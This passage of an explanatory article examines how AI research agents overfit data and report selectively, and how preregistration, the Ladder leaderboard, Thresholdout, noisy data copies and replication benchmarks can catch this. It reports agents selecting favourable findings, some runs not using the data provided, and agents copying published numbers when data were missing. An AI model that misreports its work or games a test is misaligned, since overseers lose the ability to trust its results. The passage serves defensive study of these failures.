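The main drawback is having to wait for the next qualifying model. Someone who filed a plan on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average, with a median of 10.3. The next model may also be unsuitable. Two of Google's models gave too few usable answers on the diary task, so the plan has to specify when to reject a model and wait for the next one. It must also define the qualifying models clearly enough for an outsider to apply the definition, which is difficult when companies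 keep starting and ending product lines.

Using a newer model without a plan would not be enough. Four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations, and a researcher who is free to search will find one that works.

Thomas and colleagues suggest building their method into research agents, but the method would help only with the parts of a project that depend on a language model's judgment. In the think-tank run, the result came from a regression, and a newer model that reran it would get the same p-value regardless of how the first agent had chosen the regression. Letting the newer model choose the analysis would not solve the problem either, because it would work from the same data, with the same chance patterns.

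### Whether a full plan leaves room for exploration

People often use agents because they do not know which analysis to run. If a plan settles every choice in advance, the agent can only run a script, and it may miss the most interesting pattern in the data. Vaccaro replies that preregistration does not forbid exploration. Researchers can report an unexpected finding as exploratory, then register a new study to test it. They can also plan for some surprises with rules such as "if the agents answer fewer than 20% of the questions correctly, give them more context".

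CONFIRM shows how this can work with agents. In one case it withheld a claim that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, because the analysis had not adjusted for the version of the software used to process the scans, which was related to participants' age. The agent proposed adding the software version as a control variable. The new analysis passed every check, first on the data used for the search and then on held-out data. The original claim stayed on record as withheld, and every revised analysis counted towards the number of tests.

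Most of the agent's other discoveries failed on the separate data. In a typical experiment, the agent revised 215 withheld claims and found 70 new analyses that passed every check on the search data. Of the candidates tested on the separate data, only 17% passed again. Some probably failed because the samples were too small, since more than half of the claims that the system had confirmed without any search also had too few participants in the separate data. Even so, a reader who saw only the 70 successes would have greatly overestimated how many to believe.

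Separating exploration from confirmation is therefore a good answer to the objection when more data are available. The agent can search freely at little cost, and the main expense is still the new data. The answer is weaker for one-time events, because nobody can go back and survey more restaurants from the time of New Jersey's minimum-wage increase. With such data, researchers have to register the analysis before the agent opens the file, or let the agent explore and correct for the selection afterwards.

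## Held-back data and replication

An agent cannot fit its analysis to data it has never seen. A data holder can therefore let the agent search one part of a dataset freely and hold back the rest to test its findings. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. In practice, people and agents often check the test score, change something and check again, and each check makes the test set a little less useful.

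### Why a test set wears out

If someone fixes 1,000 models in advance and tests them all on the same cases, the best score will be too high, but the excess grows slowly with the number of models. The excess can grow much faster when each new model depends on earlier scores.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that repeated submissions can raise a contestant's leaderboard score without improving predictions on new cases. In its example, the task is to guess 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each label. Each of these submissions beat 50% slightly, by luck, and the vote adds up their small advantages. The combined guess scores well on those 4,000 labels but is still right only half the time on new cases.

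The table gives approximate expected scores when the true accuracy of every submission is 50%.

| Random submissions | Best single submission | Vote of those above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | 52% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 81% |

The damage in the last column depends on the ratio of submissions to test cases, so 100 submissions on 400 cases cause as much damage as 1,000 on 4,000.

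The same thing can happen without an attack. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-back cases and 10,000 variables, all unrelated to the label. The analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was large enough in both halves of the data, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and measured its accuracy on the held-back half. The measured accuracy was 63%, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. It was inflated because the analyst had already used the held-back data to choose the variables. An agent might well choose variables this way, because checking each one on held-back data seems careful.

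### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that reveals a new score only when it beats the best so far by a set margin, called the step. Suppose the best displayed score is 80% and the step is one percentage point. If the next submission scores 80.7%, the leaderboard still shows 80%. If the one after that scores 81.4%, the leaderboard rounds it to the nearest step and shows 81%, which becomes the score to beat.

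With a step of one point, the displayed score can change only about 100 times, however many submissions an agent makes. The agent's later models can depend on the test data only through those changes. This limits the number of paths the search can take, and a large enough test set gives accurate scores along all of them.

With n test cases and k submissions, the displayed score will probably be close to the true score of the best submission so far, with an error of the order of

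(log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3).

There is no cap on k. With an ordinary leaderboard, the attack produces an error that grows with √(k ÷ n).

The Ladder's guarantee is loose at realistic test-set sizes. For 10,000 test cases and the most favourable step size, the formula in the proof gives 95% confidence that the error is below about 16 percentage points after 1,000 submissions, and below about 19 after a million. The bound barely grows with the number of submissions, which is useful to anyone who runs agents, but a 16-point margin is too wide to judge a two-point gain. In simulations, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Under the attack, its error was no larger than the luckiest random submission would produce by chance.

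Blum and Hardt also made a version of the Ladder that sets the step automatically, by requiring an improvement of about one standard error. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings were almost the same as the official ones. The contest had little overfitting to begin with, so this test could not show whether the Ladder prevents it.

The Ladder suits contests better than some kinds of research. If an agent removes one component of its model to see how much worse the model gets, it can't find out from the leaderboard, which just repeats the previous best score.

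Parallel agents are a more serious problem. When each team has its own Ladder, the guarantee depends on nobody controlling several teams. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An operator who gives each of 50 agents its own Ladder and pools what they learn could need about 50 times as much test data. The operator can avoid this by sending every agent's submissions through the same Ladder.

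### The reusable holdout

Thresholdout, a method from Dwork and colleagues, handles queries about any model, including poor ones. The agent has full access to the training data but can query the held-back data only through a program. The agent can request any average over cases, such as a model's accuracy, and the program compares that average on the two datasets.

Suppose the threshold is four points. If a model is 82% accurate on the training data and 81% on the held-back data, the program returns the training figure, 82%. The agent learns only that the two scores are close. If another model scores 95% and 81%, the program returns 81% with a little random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the program stops answering. It also adds noise to the threshold so the agent can't find the exact held-back score by trial and error.

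With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-back dataset, as long as the number of overfitted models grows more slowly than the square of that size.

The word "exponentially" makes the result sound better than it is. For 1,000 questions, a budget of 10 overfitted models, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof requires about 69 million held-back cases. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those settings for direct use, and their simulation used looser ones with 10,000 cases. The false 63% accuracy disappeared, and the reported accuracy was off by at most four points. When 20 of the variables were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

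An agent that trains large neural networks would exhaust the budget quickly, because such models usually do much better on their training data than on new data. The first estimate could instead be a score on a separate validation set, since the proof does not require it to come from the training data. The program would then intervene only when the agent had overfitted the validation set.

SparseValidate, a related method also from Dwork and colleagues, is simpler to use for hypothesis tests. The agent asks yes-or-no questions about the held-back data, and the program limits how often the answer can be yes. Suppose an agent finds up to 20 candidate effects in the training data and tests them one at a time on the held-back data, learning only whether each one passes and stopping at the first pass. Every answer before that is "failed", so the answers can't steer the agent towards chance patterns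 in the held-back data. An ordinary Bonferroni correction for 20 tests is therefore enough. If the agent saw each p-value, it could use near misses to choose the next test, and this simple argument would no longer apply.

### What happened when people reused test sets

Thousands of papers have reported results on the same few image collections. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues tested whether much of the reported progress was overfitting. They built new test sets for two of these collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped significantly on the new images, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

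If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the gains should have shrunk on new images, but they did not. The paper attributes the lower scores to slightly harder images in the new sets. The comparison is stronger evidence about which model is better than about how accurate any of them is, because the old scores still overstated accuracy on the new images.

Roelofs and colleagues studied Kaggle contests, where the organisers score submissions on public cases during the contest and on private cases at the end. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), the study covered about a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the public ranking was a remarkably good guide to the private one. It adds that the ImageNet result had deeply surprised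 its authors.

Blum and Hardt had already suggested one explanation. People who use a test set only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule, and they ignore the small fluctuations that the attack exploits.

### Whether agents wear test sets out faster

Human contestants also make few submissions. In the photo contest, 200 teams made about nine successful submissions each, scored on 3,600 public cases. With so few submissions, even the voting attack would gain only about one percentage point on a yes-or-no task. An agent that can run the scoring program might make 10,000 attempts on the same number of cases, and the attack would then make random guesses appear about 83% accurate.

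Kaggle contestants also have little reason to overfit the public leaderboard, because winning depends on their score on the private cases. A research agent, however, often reports the same score that guided its search. The human record is therefore most reassuring for agents whose operators copy the contests' rules by limiting submissions and computing the final score on data that nobody has used.

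*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) is closer to what agents do, because it covers software that automatically searches for a model's best settings. Overtuning occurs when the search moves to settings that look better on the validation data but are worse on new data. It occurred in about 40% of the study's runs, which is too often to ignore, though this figure doesn't measure how much accuracy those runs lost.

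Two 2026 experiments that tested agents on hidden data are also fairly reassuring. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found no sign of overfitting after 72 hours of search guided by one hidden validation set, and the training methods found by Anthropic's agents still worked on withheld benchmarks. But both groups controlled the scoring carefully, and neither experiment shows what happens when an agent can query a small test set thousands of times and keep every tiny gain.

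### Noise as bait

A data holder can also release a slightly altered copy of the data and keep the original for checking. *Screening p-Hackers* (Echenique and He, 2021) proposes this to catch people who search for significant results. Statistical agencies such as the US Census Bureau already add noise to some of their data to protect privacy.

In one model, researchers look for the cause of a disease among a vast number of yes-or-no variables, such as genetic variants. One variable is the true cause and matches the outcome in every person. Before releasing the data, the holder flips each value of each variable with a small probability. A p-hacker with no idea of the cause searches for any variable that matches the outcome perfectly in the released copy. An informed researcher considers only two candidates, the true cause and a plausible alternative. The holder then checks the proposed cause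 against the original data.

With 100 people and a 1% chance of flipping each value, a variable that matches perfectly in the released copy has at least one flipped value with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63.4%.

Such a variable is a bait because it does not match perfectly in the original data. The p-hacker chooses a bait 63.4% of the time, even knowing that baits exist, because a perfect match is still the best guess. The informed researcher almost never does, because a few flipped values can't make the wrong one of the two candidates look better.

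The trick works less well for the results that agents usually report. A regression coefficient only has to be significant, which is much easier to achieve than a perfect match. If the variables are evenly split between yes and no, flipping 1% of the values reduces a correlation by only 2% on average. A spurious result with a z-statistic of 2.5 in the released copy would then average 2.45 in the original, where it would still be significant about 99% of the time. Flipping 25% of the values would expose about four in five such results, but it would also halve every real correlation, so honest researchers would need four times as much data to find them. Echenique and He report the same basic trade-off in a more realistic simulation.

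To use this method with an agent, the data holder would give the agent the noisy copy, freeze its final script and run that script on the original data. Adding noise has an advantage over holding back cases when the cases depend on one another, as in a time series or a social network, because such data are hard to split into two independent parts.

The data holder should release only one noisy copy. Echenique and He show that each new release makes the noise less effective, because a p-hacker can compare the copies, and that eventually the noise is no longer worth adding. An agent that could check many proposals against the original data would also gradually learn about that data, as with any test set.

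An auditor could instead add decoys, such as shuffled copies of real variables, which have no real relation to the outcome. If half of the candidate variables were decoys and the agent's findings were pure luck, about half of the findings should involve a decoy. The agent might notice the decoys if their values made no sense beside the other columns. Luo and colleagues came closest to testing such methods on agents when they flipped labels, which exposed several runs that had not used the data provided.

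### Ways to repeat a study

Researchers use "replication" for several kinds of check. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) defines reproduction as trying to obtain the same findings from the original data and methods, and replication as applying the methods to new data. Reanalysis falls between the two because it applies different methods to the original data.

| Check | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
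|---|---|---|
| Run the original code on the original data | Invented or miscopied numbers, missing files, steps done by hand | Selective reporting, errors in the code, a gamed metric |
| Analyse the original data differently | Coding errors, results that depend on one unusual choice | Chance patterns that appear in most analyses of those data |
| Run the original analysis on new data of the same kind | Lucky findings, benchmark overfitting | Confounding, shortcuts that also work on the new data |
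| Run it on data from another source | Shortcuts tied to the first source | Confounding common to both sources |

Agents make the first check take much less work, but that check reveals the least about selection. The think-tank brief, for example, would pass it easily. New data reveal the most, but collecting them is still expensive.

### What a failed replication shows

A finding can fail on new data because the agent picked a lucky result, or because the replication was too small to reliably detect a real effect. Suppose the original p-value was 0.05 and the true effect is as large as the estimate. A replication of the same size then has only about a 50% chance of being significant. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many participants as the original study had, or about eight times as many if that study overestimated the effect by a factor of two.

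The effect may also differ between the two groups of people, for example if a training programme helped in a city with many vacancies and did nothing in one with few. The replicators may have made a mistake. They may also have reported selectively, since an agent that expects a finding to be false can search for an analysis in which it disappears. Replicators should therefore decide on their analysis in advance, as the original researchers should have done.

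Even if a finding was a fluke, its failure to replicate does not prove that anyone selected it. A planned test can also give a false positive, which will usually fail on new data just as a p-hacked result would. Successful replication does not rule out selection either. GPT-6-Luna selected its findings in the simulated employment trials, but when the programme had a large effect, most of those findings were real and would have held up.

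Replicating many of an agent's findings is more informative than replicating one. Suppose an auditor tries to replicate 40 findings, using studies that would each detect the reported effect 80% of the time. If the reports were accurate, about 32 replications should succeed. If only 12 do, the agent's reports are unreliable as a group, and the auditor can use logs or replays to find out whether selective reporting is the cause.

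### Agents that rerun published code

Agents are already good at getting other people's code to run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested them on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 published papers. Each task required one result, such as a regression coefficient. The researchers first ran the code themselves and kept only results that matched the publication three times in a row, apart from ten tasks that lacked necessary data. They removed the papers' titles, authors and other identifying details from the files.

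Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1% correctly. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers and Codex for 35.8%. Much of the difference came from practical obstacles such as missing software packages and file paths that existed only on the original author's computer. Codex produced no answer on 17.8% of tasks, even though the researchers gave it extra instructions for repairing code.

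The ten tasks with missing data are more interesting to an auditor because the right response was to report that there were no data. The researchers repeated the test with the published paper among the files, and again with a prompt encouraging agents to confirm the paper's results. In that prompt, they told the agent to try other defensible approaches and choose the results that "most closely align with the analyses reported in the original paper".

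| What the agent received | Claude Code, missing data recognised | Codex, missing data recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Code, data, the paper and the confirmatory prompt | 70.0% | 60.0% |

The confirmatory prompt reduced recognition only for Codex, from 90% to 60%. Claude Code's recognition had already fallen from 100% to 63.3% when it received the paper, and rose to 70% with the prompt. Alizadeh and colleagues describe this as a fall from 100% to 70%, but that combines the effect of the prompt with that of the paper. With only 30 answers (ten tasks in three runs), Codex's fall amounts to nine answers and Claude Code's rise to two.

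When the agents failed to recognise missing data, they tended to take the number from the paper. Codex's accuracy on all tasks rose from 62.1% to 74.1% with the paper and the confirmatory prompt, but copying may explain some of this gain, because the published number was the right answer on almost every task. Accuracy with code and data alone is better evidence that an agent can reproduce results.

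A similar comparison used 28 social-science projects from an older collection, CORE-Bench. Both agents scored 100% when they could see titles and authors. Without them, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%, which suggests that the agents had found or inferred some answers by identifying the paper. An auditor should therefore withhold the paper from the agent that runs the code, then use an ordinary program to compare the agent's numbers with the paper's.

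These tests leave out the case an auditor most needs to catch, where the code runs but gives a different number from the one in the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues excluded such results to measure the agents' ability separately from the quality of the original code. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) included them, and had agents choose one of four ratings for how well the findings of each of 112 social-science papers could be reproduced. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the best agent chose the right rating 36.6% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. That agent used an older model, so current models may do much better.

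### Agents that replicate studies on new data

Nguyen and colleagues tested agents on 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tried to replicate on new data. Twenty of the claims had met the teams' preregistered criteria and 19 had not. The agents had to extract the details of each original study, look for new data online, plan the analysis, run it and decide whether the claim met the criteria.

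An agent running on GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team on 30 of the 39 claims (77%). Agreement was 67% with o3, 62% with GPT-4o, and 49%, about the same as tossing a coin, with GPT-5-mini. With so few claims, the true rate for GPT-5 could plausibly be between about 61% and 89%. All four models are now old.

The agents often ran the code successfully but still reached the wrong verdict. In the main test, they had to translate code from other languages into Python. This avoided many installation problems, but a faulty translation could change the numbers without producing an error message. When GPT-5 received only the data and had to write the code itself, it agreed with the human teams less often.

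Finding suitable data was the hardest part. For 12 of the 19 studies whose replication data were available online, GPT-5 found at least one of the sources the human team had used, but it found all of them for only three. Most of the links it returned did not lead to those sources, though some might have been usable for a different replication.

The 77% does not include these failures, because Nguyen and colleagues gave every agent the right data. An agent that had to find its own data would sometimes test the claim on unsuitable data, and a careless reader could then mistake the mismatch for evidence against the original study.
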